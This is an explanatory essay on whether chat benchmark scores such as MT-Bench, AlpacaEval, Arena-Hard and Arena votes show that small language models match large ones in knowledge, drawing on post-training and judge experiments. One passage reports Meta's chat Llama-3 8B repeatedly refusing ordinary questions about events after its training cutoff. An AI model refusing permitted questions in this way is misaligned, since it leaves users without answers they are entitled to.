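# Can chat benchmarks show that a small language model knows as much as a large one?

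## What chat benchmarks measure, and the claim that a small model matches a large one

A language model is a program that produces text a piece at a time. Developers usually state its size as a number of parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. They compare models using benchmarks, which are shared tests that produce a score. Some benchmarks check answers against a key, but in most chat benchmarks, people or another language model rate open-ended answers or pick the better of two. Since 2023, small models have repeatedly matched the chat benchmark scores of models many times their size, but this does not necessarily mean that they know as much.

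An early case was Zephyr-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters that the model-hosting company Hugging Face released in October 2023. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) compared it with Llama-2-Chat-70B, a chat model from Meta ten times as large. On MT-Bench, where OpenAI's GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10, Zephyr averaged 7.34 and Llama 6.86. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, Llama scored higher, with 69.83 percent to Zephyr's 61.44 percent.

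The Zephyr team acknowledged that scale matters more for the exam results and that larger models do better on some knowledge-intensive tasks. But their table also shows Zephyr outscoring larger models on tests with an answer key. Falcon-Instruct, with 40 billion parameters, got 55.45 percent on MMLU, six points below Zephyr. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, Zephyr beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama by 57.44 to 44.92. Parameter counts alone are therefore not enough to refute a claim that a small model knows as much as a large one.

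Companies still make such parity claims (claims that a small model equals a much larger one in some respect). In its *Gemma 4* announcement of April 2026, Google reported that its 31-billion-parameter model ranked third among open models on the Arena leaderboard, which is based on users' votes, and wrote that Gemma 4 "outcompetes models 20x its size" there. The claim is about votes, and whether it is also evidence about knowledge depends on how these models acquire their chat skills and on what goes into the score.

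### How a small model becomes a good chat model

Every chat model starts as a base model. In a long first stage of training, the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the piece of text that comes next. Most of the facts a model ever sees are in this text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, list about 1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of first-stage training for the base model LLaMA-13B. They then trained it on 370 million more tokens, roughly 1/2,700 as many, to make the chat model Vicuna-13B.

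A base model continues text and is often bad at answering people. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Zephyr's base model was Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI, and its post-training had two steps.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate example answers to prompts. Good answers are expensive to write by hand, so Tunstall and colleagues took them from a more capable model, a practice called distillation. They used UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues that GPT-3.5-Turbo had generated. Training on all of it produced a model that got capital letters wrong and prefaced some answers with a remark about having no personal experiences, even when the question was how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitals, filtered out the unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 examples. These changes improved how the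 model answered but had little to do with its knowledge.

Then came preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models and GPT-4's ratings of all four. For each prompt the team took the top-rated answer as the winner, $y_w$, and one of the other three at random as the loser, $y_l$. The method they used, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the parameters so as to increase, on average over the pairs,

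$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability when supervised fine-tuning ended. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ (0.1 for Zephyr) controls how far the model may move from its fine-tuned starting point. The expression grows when the winning answer becomes more likely, relative to the losing one, than it was under $\pi_0$. Whether the winning answer is true affects the expression only through GPT-4's ratings, which covered honesty along with helpfulness and instruction-following.

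Training raised the chat scores substantially, though runs typically took only two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. One pass of supervised fine-tuning brought Mistral 7B to 6.64 on MT-Bench, and adding one pass of preference optimisation brought it to 7.00. Preference optimisation without the fine-tuning gave only 4.76, because the model had not learned the basic form of a conversation. The released model had three passes of preference optimisation and scored 7.34.

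GPT-4 both picked the winners in the training pairs and marked the MT-Bench answers. Tunstall and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study, because GPT-4 is known to be biased towards models distilled from it and towards wordy answers that may be incorrect.

### From answers to a score

MT-Bench is the simplest of the four best-known chat benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and humanities with social science. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 reads the conversation and rates each response from 1 to 10, with instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level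 of detail. It can also get a reference answer for mathematics, but most of the 80 questions have none. The final score is the plain average of the 160 ratings.

Accuracy is one of six criteria on the judge's list, and the knowledge categories supply a quarter of the conversations. Even in those categories, the questions are broad. In the published sample, the model has to explain how GDP, inflation and unemployment relate and how fiscal and monetary policy affect them, then explain it again as if to a five-year-old. A model can do well on that with textbook economics and a friendly tone.

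The average is also noisy because it comes from only 80 questions. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) measured how many pairs among 20 leading models had 95 percent confidence intervals that did not overlap. On MT-Bench, 22.6 percent of pairs did. Zephyr's lead of about half a point over Llama may be real, but it is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

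AlpacaEval uses more prompts, a fixed set of 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline model both answer each instruction, and a judge model compares the two answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the score is the average of those probabilities, as a percentage. A model compared with itself scores 50 percent by construction.

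A model's AlpacaEval win rate depends on the baseline it is compared with. Zephyr's evaluation used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that almost any decent chat model could beat. Zephyr won 90.60 percent of the time and Llama-2-Chat-70B 92.66 percent, each with a standard error of about one point. GPT-4 won 95.28 percent. Against such a weak baseline, win rates are close to the maximum, and models of quite different ability score within a few points of each other. By 2024 the baseline and the judge were both GPT-4 Turbo, and the GPT-4 versions on the leaderboard won between 16 and 24 percent, so these win rates cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

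Dubois and colleagues also added a correction for length, because judges tend to prefer longer answers. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms: which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the baseline's answer, and how hard the instruction was. Then they set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate, as if both answers were equally long. This adjusts for one feature of presentation but doesn't check whether the answers are factually correct.

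Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard to have harder prompts. They began with 200,000 prompts that real users had typed into Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, longer conversations and anything not in English. They sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then scored each prompt by how many of seven qualities it had, among them specificity, domain knowledge, problem-solving and technical accuracy. They discarded prompts with fewer than six of the seven qualities and topics with an average score below five. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics, for a total of 500.

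In Arena-Hard, a judge model first writes its own solution to each prompt, then compares the tested model's answer with that of a strong baseline (GPT-4-0314, for example) on a five-point scale from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. It does this twice, swapping the order of the answers, because judges often favour whichever comes first. The resulting 1,000 judgments per model are used to compute a win rate against the baseline. Arena-Hard separated 87.4 percent of model pairs, compared with 22.6 percent for MT-Bench on the same pairs. It also requires more expertise than the other automated tests, but most of its prompts are technical problems, and solving a problem is different from recalling a fact such as who signed a treaty. Here too, the judge has no answer key and relies on its own solution.

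Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by people's votes. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models whose names are hidden. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that point do not count towards the ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes by January 2024.

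To get a ranking out of so many scattered duels, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It assigns each model $m$ a single number $\xi_m$ and assumes that the probability of $m$ beating another model $m'$ is

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

A computer then searches for the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable. Only differences matter: adding ten to every $\xi$ changes no prediction. Because the numbers are small and hard to read, Arena stretches and shifts them to look like chess ratings, which LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls a purely cosmetic change. On the chess scale a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and the formula for ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$ becomes

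$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Zephyr and Llama can serve as the worked example. In the table in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December post from the research group that then ran the site, Llama-2-70B-chat has 1069 points and Zephyr-7B-beta 1045, each from more than 8,000 votes. The gap is 24 points, 24/400 is 0.06, and $10^{-0.06}$ is about 0.87. Llama's chance of winning is therefore 1/1.87, or about 53 percent, where a tie counts as half a win. If a hundred visitors compared the two, the formula predicts about 53 wins for a model ten times the size of its opponent. (Human voters, unlike GPT-4 on MT-Bench, had the larger model slightly ahead.)

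The same calculation works for newer claims. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page lists the 31-billion-parameter model at 1451 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 1354. The 97-point gap is a clear lead, but the smaller model would be expected to win only about 64 percent of the time.

Two models can share a rank simply because there are too few votes to separate them. Chiang and colleagues compute a model's rank as one plus the number of models that are better by more than the margin of error. Under the policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena asks for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. With 1,000 votes between two evenly matched models, the margin of error on the win rate is about ±3 percentage points, or about ±20 rating points.

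### What makes an answer win

All four benchmarks reduce an answer to a rating or a preference. An answer can do well because it follows the user's instructions (giving three examples when asked for three, for instance), because it is pleasant to read, with a clear order and a suitable length and tone, or because its facts are right. It can have any of these properties without the others.

At the start of their paper, Zheng and colleagues compare answers from two models, the base model LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, a chat model built from it. The first question, from an exam, is about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. Both models correctly answer that the money supply increases. The user then asks for three examples of how this affects their daily life. LLaMA repeats its point about the money supply, while Vicuna writes three numbered paragraphs on interest rates, inflation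 and employment. GPT-4 judges Vicuna the winner.

The verdict is obviously correct on the first two counts, since Vicuna's answer did what the user asked and was readable, and LLaMA's failed at both. But the first paragraph of Vicuna's answer gets the economics backwards. According to that paragraph, interest rates on mortgages and car loans may go up when the Fed buys bonds and drives up demand for them. Bond purchases actually push bond prices up and interest rates down. GPT-4 still called the answer "relevant and accurate". One conversation with an old judge can't show how often this happens, but it does show that an answer can win on following instructions and presentation despite a plain factual error, which the score doesn't record.

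Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method combines accuracy, relevance and creativity in a single number. Human votes have the same problem. Dubois and colleagues, who treat Chatbot Arena as the standard to imitate, warn that internet users may pay more attention to surface features than to things that are hard to check, such as factuality. People usually ask questions because they don't know the answers, so they are poorly placed to judge whether a response is correct. LMSYS (2024) introduced a version of Arena that adjusts for some surface features, namely answer length and the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. As with AlpacaEval's correction, the adjusted score still measures preference.

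Many prompts also require almost no stored facts about the world. For example, when a user asks a model to make an email more polite, the email already contains the names, the dates and the request. The model needs a command of English and some idea of office manners, and a 7-billion-parameter model has plenty of both. If a model had ten times as much stored knowledge, the extra knowledge would not show in its response.

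Arena prompts often don't depend on a rare fact. When LMSYS sorted 50,000 of them by topic, the examples it printed included a scene from a novel with a wicked lamia, a question about free speech and misinformation, and a request for five suggestions on how to write software with fewer bugs. Some prompts do depend on a rare fact, but the rating averages them with all the others. Suppose one vote in ten depends on such a fact, and the small model wins only 20 percent of those. It needs to win just over 53 percent of the remaining votes to tie with the large model (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.533 = 0.50). The small model could therefore lose heavily on the facts and still get the same rating, if its manner on ordinary requests were slightly better.

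A small model that knew as much as a large one but wrote clumsily would get a poor chat score. A difference in ratings therefore doesn't establish a difference in knowledge, and two models with the same rating may still differ greatly in how much they know.

### Equal on which facts, asked how?

The claim that a small model "knows as much as" a large one is too vague to test. It needs to specify which facts it covers, or at least which kind. Two models may both know facts that thousands of web pages repeat, such as the capital of France, while only one knows the birthplace of a minor composer. The claim also needs to specify whether the models know the same facts or just the same number of them, because two models that each answer 60 percent of a test correctly might get only some of the same questions right.

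The question format also matters. MMLU is multiple-choice, so it measures recognition, the ability to pick the right fact out of several. A question without options measures recall, because the model has to produce the fact itself. A model might recognize a fact but fail to recall it, in which case the fact is presumably somewhere in its parameters even though the model didn't produce it when asked without options. Whether that counts as knowing the fact is partly a matter of definition, but a comparison of two models has to use the same definition for both.

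And then there is search. A small model with a search engine can give facts that it never stored, which is often all a user cares about, but it is no evidence of parametric knowledge, the facts a model can give from its parameters alone. Chat leaderboards can mix the two. The 2023 Arena table that has Zephyr at 1045 and Llama at 1069 also lists two models from the company Perplexity AI that draw on current information from the web, PPLX-7B-Online at 1016 and PPLX-70B-Online at 1080. All four ratings stand in one column. (Web access was clearly no guarantee of votes, since the smaller Perplexity model came in below Zephyr.)

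One way to test the claim is to ask both models about a stated set of facts in the same form, closed-book, which means without search, tools or supplied documents. The small model knows as much of that set as the large one if it gets at least as many answers right, within the margin of error. On MMLU's facts, Zephyr fails this test against Llama-2-Chat-70B and passes it against Falcon-Instruct, at least for recognizing correct answers. The open question is how much an equal chat score alone should raise confidence that a small model would pass.

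## Training experiments: the same base model with different post-training

Zephyr and Llama-2-Chat-70B differ in size, pretraining text and post-training, so comparing them can't show which difference made their chat scores similar. In a more controlled experiment, researchers give copies of one base model different post-training, then run each copy on a chat benchmark and on a knowledge test, meaning a test with an answer key. The copies all start with the same facts. If one copy's chat score rises while its knowledge score stays flat or falls, something other than knowledge must have raised the chat score. A small model's chat score could catch up with a large one's in the same way, without the small model learning any of the facts it lacks.

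The knowledge test is the weak point of this argument. Many such tests accept an answer only in a certain form, and post-training changes the form of a model's answers. A lower score may mean that the model has lost facts, or only that its answers are now wordier.

### Copies of ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this claim by fine-tuning their own models on ChatGPT answers. The base models were GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion). They trained these on up to 150 million tokens, including about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on ShareGPT, and ChatGPT answers from a research collection and Discord servers. The post-training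 was a single pass of supervised fine-tuning.

The chat score came from 71 crowd workers, who compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts without knowing which model had written which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The team had removed prompts that closely resembled the training data and prompts about code, which crowd workers couldn't judge reliably. The workers rated the copy's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's about 70 percent of the time.

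The main knowledge test was Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, with short answers from Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31, the percentage of its answers that exactly matched the key.

| Base model | Before post-training | After broad imitation of ChatGPT | After imitation on factual questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

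Training on broad imitation data, the kind that impressed the crowd workers, lowered the smaller model's score by seven points and the larger model's by five. Scores on MMLU and a coding test stayed level or dropped, and adding more imitation data didn't help.

The copies did pick up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13 percent of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81 percent of the time, close to the 83 percent for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. The correlation between the length of the model's answers and the length of ChatGPT's rose from −0.11 to 0.62, compared with 0.67 between two ChatGPT answers. GPT-4 judged 57 percent of LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone before imitation training and 99 percent after 20 million tokens.

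One printed example is a question about two reinforcement learning methods and how one improves on the other. Both ChatGPT's answer and the copy's have an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. According to Gudibande and colleagues, ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct but the copy's is completely wrong.

For the copies in the last column of the table, however, the team gave ChatGPT sample questions and answers from Natural Questions and had it write 6,000 more of the same kind. Training on these examples narrowed the gap between LLaMA-13B and ChatGPT from eleven points to four, so post-training can raise a knowledge score substantially.

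It probably did so mostly without adding facts, though. Six thousand question-answer pairs can cover only a small fraction of what people ask Google. But they are good practice in the form that the test requires, since the team had told ChatGPT to keep the answers to "just a few words". How much this practice helped depends on whether the untrained LLaMA saw examples of that form in its prompt. The paper is inconsistent about this, reporting three examples per prompt in its description of the setup but zero in the caption of the results table.

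Gudibande and colleagues attribute the lower scores after broad imitation to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests, and they think the models' knowledge was largely unaffected. If they are right, the same 7-billion-parameter model, with roughly the same knowledge, can score anywhere from 10 to 22 on Natural Questions depending on its post-training. The two LLaMA sizes differed by only three points before post-training. A single short-answer test is therefore weak evidence that one chat model knows more than another, unless the difference in scores is large.

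### Preference optimisation on Llama-3-8B

These copies are old, and they were trained without preference optimisation, which was a standard step by 2024. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation on Meta's Llama-3-8B. They compared three collections of examples for the fine-tuning: Tulu, with 330,000 examples; Magpie, with 450,000 generated by a chat model; and UltraChat, with the roughly 200,000 used to train Zephyr. They then applied direct preference optimisation with 60,000 examples from UltraFeedback, also as in Zephyr's training.

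| Fine-tuning data | Arena-Hard, before and after preference optimisation | World knowledge, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 |

In all three cases the chat score went up and the knowledge score went down. The 95 percent margin of error on each knowledge score is half a point, so the losses, though small, are probably real.

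All six models are the same size and started from the same base model. After preference optimisation, the Magpie and UltraChat models have almost the same knowledge score, 21.8 and 21.4, but Magpie's Arena-Hard score is three times UltraChat's. Tulu before preference optimisation has the best knowledge score of the six and the lowest Arena-Hard score.

However, the ten tests labelled "world knowledge" also measure other skills. More than half of the questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but the rest include competition mathematics, coding and logic puzzles, so part of the drop may be in reasoning rather than factual knowledge.

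In the clearest case for the argument, the chat score rose without a drop in knowledge. Feuer and colleagues also tried other preference methods on the UltraChat model. With one of them, ORPO, the model scored 11.5 on Arena-Hard and 23.6 on world knowledge, slightly above the 23.2 of the model without preference training. The paper lists that model's Arena-Hard score as 9.2 in one table and 4.36 in another, so the chat score rose, but by an uncertain amount.

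Later training runs also suggest that the drop isn't a general rule. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, scored 40.6 percent on MMLU before preference optimisation and between 40.2 and 42.2 percent afterwards, depending on which of eight datasets was used. With UltraFeedback, the dataset in Feuer and colleagues' experiments, it scored 41.2 percent.

In one recent case, chat and recall scores rose and then fell together. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives scores for a 32-billion-parameter model after each of three post-training steps. The institute had introduced these steps in *Tülu 3* (2024): supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. On AlpacaEval, the model scored 42.2, 69.7 and 59.8 after the three steps. On PopQA, a set of short-answer questions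 about people, places and works, many of them obscure, it scored 23.7, 28.5 and 25.0.

The model's PopQA score probably changed because of how readily it answered or the form of its answers. It is unlikely that preference optimisation taught it the answers to another 5 percent of the questions and that reinforcement learning then removed most of them. Over both steps together, its AlpacaEval score rose by 17.6 points and its PopQA score by 1.3.

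### Lost facts or a changed manner

Feuer and colleagues showed that a model's score can fall sharply even when the model loses no knowledge. Chat models take conversations in a particular template, with markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The team gave a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on UltraChat the same questions in different templates, without changing its parameters. Its average on LiveBench, a set of tests with answer keys, was 14.1 with one template and 3.8 with another. The 1.8 points that Magpie's model lost are small compared with this ten-point difference.

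İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, approached the question by undoing part of the post-training. Their method, partial adaptation, needs the parameters of a base model, $W_B$, and those of the chat model that the developer made from it, $W_I$. It then mixes them:

$$W_\lambda = W_B + \lambda\,(W_I - W_B)$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model, $\lambda = 1$ gives the chat model, and values in between give models with weaker post-training. The mixing requires no further training. İrsoy and colleagues varied $\lambda$ in steps of one eighth for 18 open models and ran each mixture on 21 tests, with worked examples in the prompt. The tests included MMLU and Natural Questions, but also reading comprehension and financial news classification.

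All 18 models had their best average at some $\lambda$ below 1. Llama-3 8B scored 59.4 as a base model, 58.3 as a chat model and 61.9 halfway between, but the halfway model's AlpacaEval win rate was 15.8 points lower than the chat model's.

The halfway model beat even the base model, which had lost nothing, so restoring knowledge erased by post-training may not fully explain its gains. Nobody had trained the mixture on new text, so its extra points presumably come from using the knowledge it already had more effectively. The tests with free answers are also scored by word overlap with the answer key, so every additional polite word lowers the score.

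Full post-training lowered the average scores of nine of the 18 models and raised those of the other nine. Newer chat models did better, and every Llama release from 3.1 onward gained. Developers seem to have learned to avoid whatever lowered these scores in earlier post-training.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives more direct evidence that post-training leaves earlier learning in place. It compares two versions of the open model OLMo 2, only one of which had seen certain documents before both went through the same official post-training. It measures how strong a trace of the documents remained in that version after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the trace to 70 percent of its original strength, but preference optimisation brought it back to 90 percent, and reinforcement learning left it near there. A later step on unrelated data could hardly have restored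 the trace if fine-tuning had erased it, so this looks more like a change in how the model behaves than like forgetting. However, a trace of a document isn't the same as the ability to answer questions about it, and which documents left the strongest traces changed a good deal during post-training.

This evidence weakens the claim that post-training destroys knowledge, but it doesn't show that the chat score measures knowledge. If it did, preference optimisation must have added enough knowledge to the Magpie model to raise its Arena-Hard score from 18.0 to 40.8, without any of that gain showing up in ten tests. Whether that is plausible depends on how much post-training can teach.

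### Whether post-training teaches only format

The best-known view is that post-training teaches a model very little. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which says that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough for post-training. To test this, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and 250 were written by hand or taken from an existing collection of tasks.

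Crowd workers then compared LIMA, the resulting model, with commercial chatbots on 300 prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of comparisons, and at least as good as Google Bard's in 58 percent. LIMA also beat a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 sample dialogues to LIMA's training data greatly improved its handling of longer conversations.

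These are all preference ratings, so they can't show where LIMA's knowledge came from. But they do show that a model can get a good chat score with little post-training data. The 1,000 examples contain about 750,000 tokens and cover topics from cooking to short fiction, which leaves little room for facts that LLaMA didn't already have.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that chat ratings were the wrong evidence. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with solutions. On a mathematics test, the LIMA copy got 14.7 percent right and the mathematics copy 46.5 percent. GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using LIMA's judging prompt. It rated the LIMA copy's answer better 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics copy's answer better 0.24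 percent.

The chat-style comparison failed badly on problems whose answer is a single number, but it doesn't fail on every kind of question. Raghavendra and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that require two facts in sequence, such as which government post the actress in a certain film later held. The copy trained on such questions got 36 percent right and the LIMA copy 21 percent, and this time GPT-4o preferred the more accurate copy, by 57 percent to 20.

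They also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors largely disappeared after 100 examples, as LIMA's hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept declining as the number of examples grew into the thousands. Feuer and colleagues likewise found that more fine-tuning data improved scores on tests with answer keys, but not on Arena-Hard.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also tries to separate format from substance. It isolates the part of post-training that affects only the final choice of each word, and adds just that part to the base model. The resulting model was safe and inoffensive, but it scored below the fully trained model on school mathematics and TruthfulQA. The paper calls these tests "knowledge-intensive", which is an exaggeration, since the first requires arithmetic and the second is about popular misconceptions.

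Much of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of the hypothesis, as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out. They replace "format" and "knowledge" with something measurable, the length of the shortest computer program that does a task well enough:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

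Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the required score, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use a model with parameters $\theta$. The program's length includes everything added to the model, such as fine-tuning data, changed parameters or a long prompt. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if the program can use a base model. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the team looked for short programs that reach the required score, which gives an upper limit on that minimum.

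For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to get strong performance out of models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Under this definition, Raghavendra and colleagues' results no longer count as a refutation, because a few thousand examples that keep improving a model's mathematics still make a short program. But post-training isn't trivial, because getting the best performance out of a base model often took programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and much shorter ones did as well after post-training.

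The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the study didn't test recall of facts. Still, the size of the addition limits what it could contain, since 151 kilobytes of plain text is about 25,000 words. A model can learn very different behavior from that much information, but not the contents of an encyclopedia.

Defenders of parity claims can use the hypothesis to argue that if a good chat style is so easy to teach, every serious developer's models will have one, and any remaining differences in chat scores will come from the base models. Gudibande and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they kept the imitation data the same and used a larger base model, ratings from crowd workers and GPT-4 rose, and so did scores on knowledge tests.

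But the argument holds only if both models' post-training is equally good. The Magpie and UltraChat versions of Llama-3-8B were both trained on hundreds of thousands of examples with the same preference optimisation, yet one scored three times as high as the other. Companies that compare their small model with someone else's large one don't use the same post-training, and they seldom publish enough detail for anyone to correct for the difference.

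### Adding facts after the first stage

These results don't rule out adding facts through post-training. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this with 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training cutoff. For each event, they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and a question that needs one more step, such as who that artist's father is.

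They ran this on the base model and on a copy that had already practised two-step questions about older facts.

| Percentage correct | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before the news | 8 | 12 |
| Practised copy, before the news | 32 | 27 |
| Base model, after fine-tuning on the news | 65 | 37 |
| Practised copy, after fine-tuning on the news | 81 | 55 |

The high scores on direct questions mean little, because those questions were in the fine-tuning data. The gains of 25 and 28 points on the two-step questions, which were not in that data, suggest that the models had learned at least some of the news in a form they could use.

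In the two rows from before the news, practice on older facts raised the score on direct questions from 8 to 32, though the practice contained no news. With only 100 questions these figures are rough, but the increase is too big to be noise. Either the base model had picked up some of the events after all and couldn't produce them when asked, or practice made it better at guessing.

The team left out Meta's own chat version of Llama-3 8B because it kept refusing to answer questions about events after its cutoff date. On a knowledge test, such a refusal counts as a wrong answer even if the model has stored the right one.

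*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes experiments with Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. Repeating a statement during fine-tuning could get the model to recite it, but not necessarily to apply it or combine it with other facts. Training for eight times as many steps did not change this. Replacing the repeated statement with 24 differently worded prompts narrowed the gap between reciting the fact and using it.

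Earlier practice may matter as much as the wording. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison of practised and unpractised models. One model first sees a set of facts in five forms of request, and another sees the same facts only as statements. Both then get identical training on 1,000 new facts, all as statements. Any difference in how well they retrieve the new facts must therefore come from the earlier practice.

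A developer who wants a small model to know particular facts can add some of them late in training, by training on those facts in many forms. Ordinary chat data isn't designed for this, and any facts it adds by accident may be false. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) recorded facts that a model made up during post-training, then tested later versions of the same model with multiple-choice questions. The later versions were more likely to pick the made-up answer, by 4.83 points on average.

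## Experiments on what judges reward: altered facts and altered style

A second kind of experiment alters a model's answers instead of training the model. Researchers take the model's existing answers to a fixed set of prompts, change one property, such as the tone or the truth of a single statement, and have the judge score them again. Everything else stays the same, so the drop in the score measures the effect of that change. If chat scores depended mainly on knowledge, false statements would lower them much more than changes in style would.

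### One model's answers, altered four ways

Feuer and colleagues ran this experiment on Arena-Hard, using answers from the highest-scoring Llama-3-8B model in their study, the Magpie version with preference optimisation. They changed one important fact in each answer by hand, for example from a claim that something always holds to a claim that it never does. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini also rewrote the answers in three ways, with instructions to keep the meaning. One version used the smallest possible vocabulary, one was as short as possible, and one had a sarcastic, jeering tone. GPT-4o-mini then judged all the versions against the usual GPT-4 baseline.

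The wrong facts lowered the model's score by 13 percent, not much more than the repetitive wording, which lowered it by 8 percent. Compression lowered it by 63 percent and sarcasm by 96 percent. The model's score with Arena-Hard's standard judge was 40.8. The same percentage drops would bring it to about 35 with a wrong fact in every answer, 15 with compressed answers and under 2 with sarcastic ones.

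But these percentages compare unequal amounts of damage, because the sarcasm is in nearly every sentence and the factual error is in only one. In the example Feuer and colleagues print, a user asks for a chatbot that can answer questions from spreadsheets and PDF files, and the model replies with more than 400 words of advice. The altered sentence tells the user to leave the extracted data inconsistently formatted so that it's easy to search. A careful reader would notice this bad advice, but the rest of the answer is as useful as before.

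The compressed version of the same answer also lost some content. The original explains what the suggested tools for reading PDF files do, while the short version only names them, so part of the penalty may have been deserved. And the judge had instructions to prefer a "conversational and friendly" tone, which sarcasm plainly violates. (The same instructions told it not to favour longer responses, which makes the 63 percent more surprising.)

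In a separate test, the team added genuine references to another model's answers, some of them only loosely related to the question. That model's score fell by about half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary. So the judge detected the padding and penalized it, but it penalized a false statement much less.

The 13 percent loss stands despite these criticisms. At least with this judge, a model can make a significant error in every long answer and lose only that much of its score. Post-training can easily make up for a loss of that size, since preference optimisation alone had more than doubled the same model's score.

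### Style ratings and overall verdicts

Feuer and colleagues also had four judges, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. They then calculated how closely the tested models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores. The average correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. With these instructions, one of the 8-billion-parameter models ranked above GPT-4, which Feuer and colleagues attribute to its wordy, didactic and blandly polite answers.

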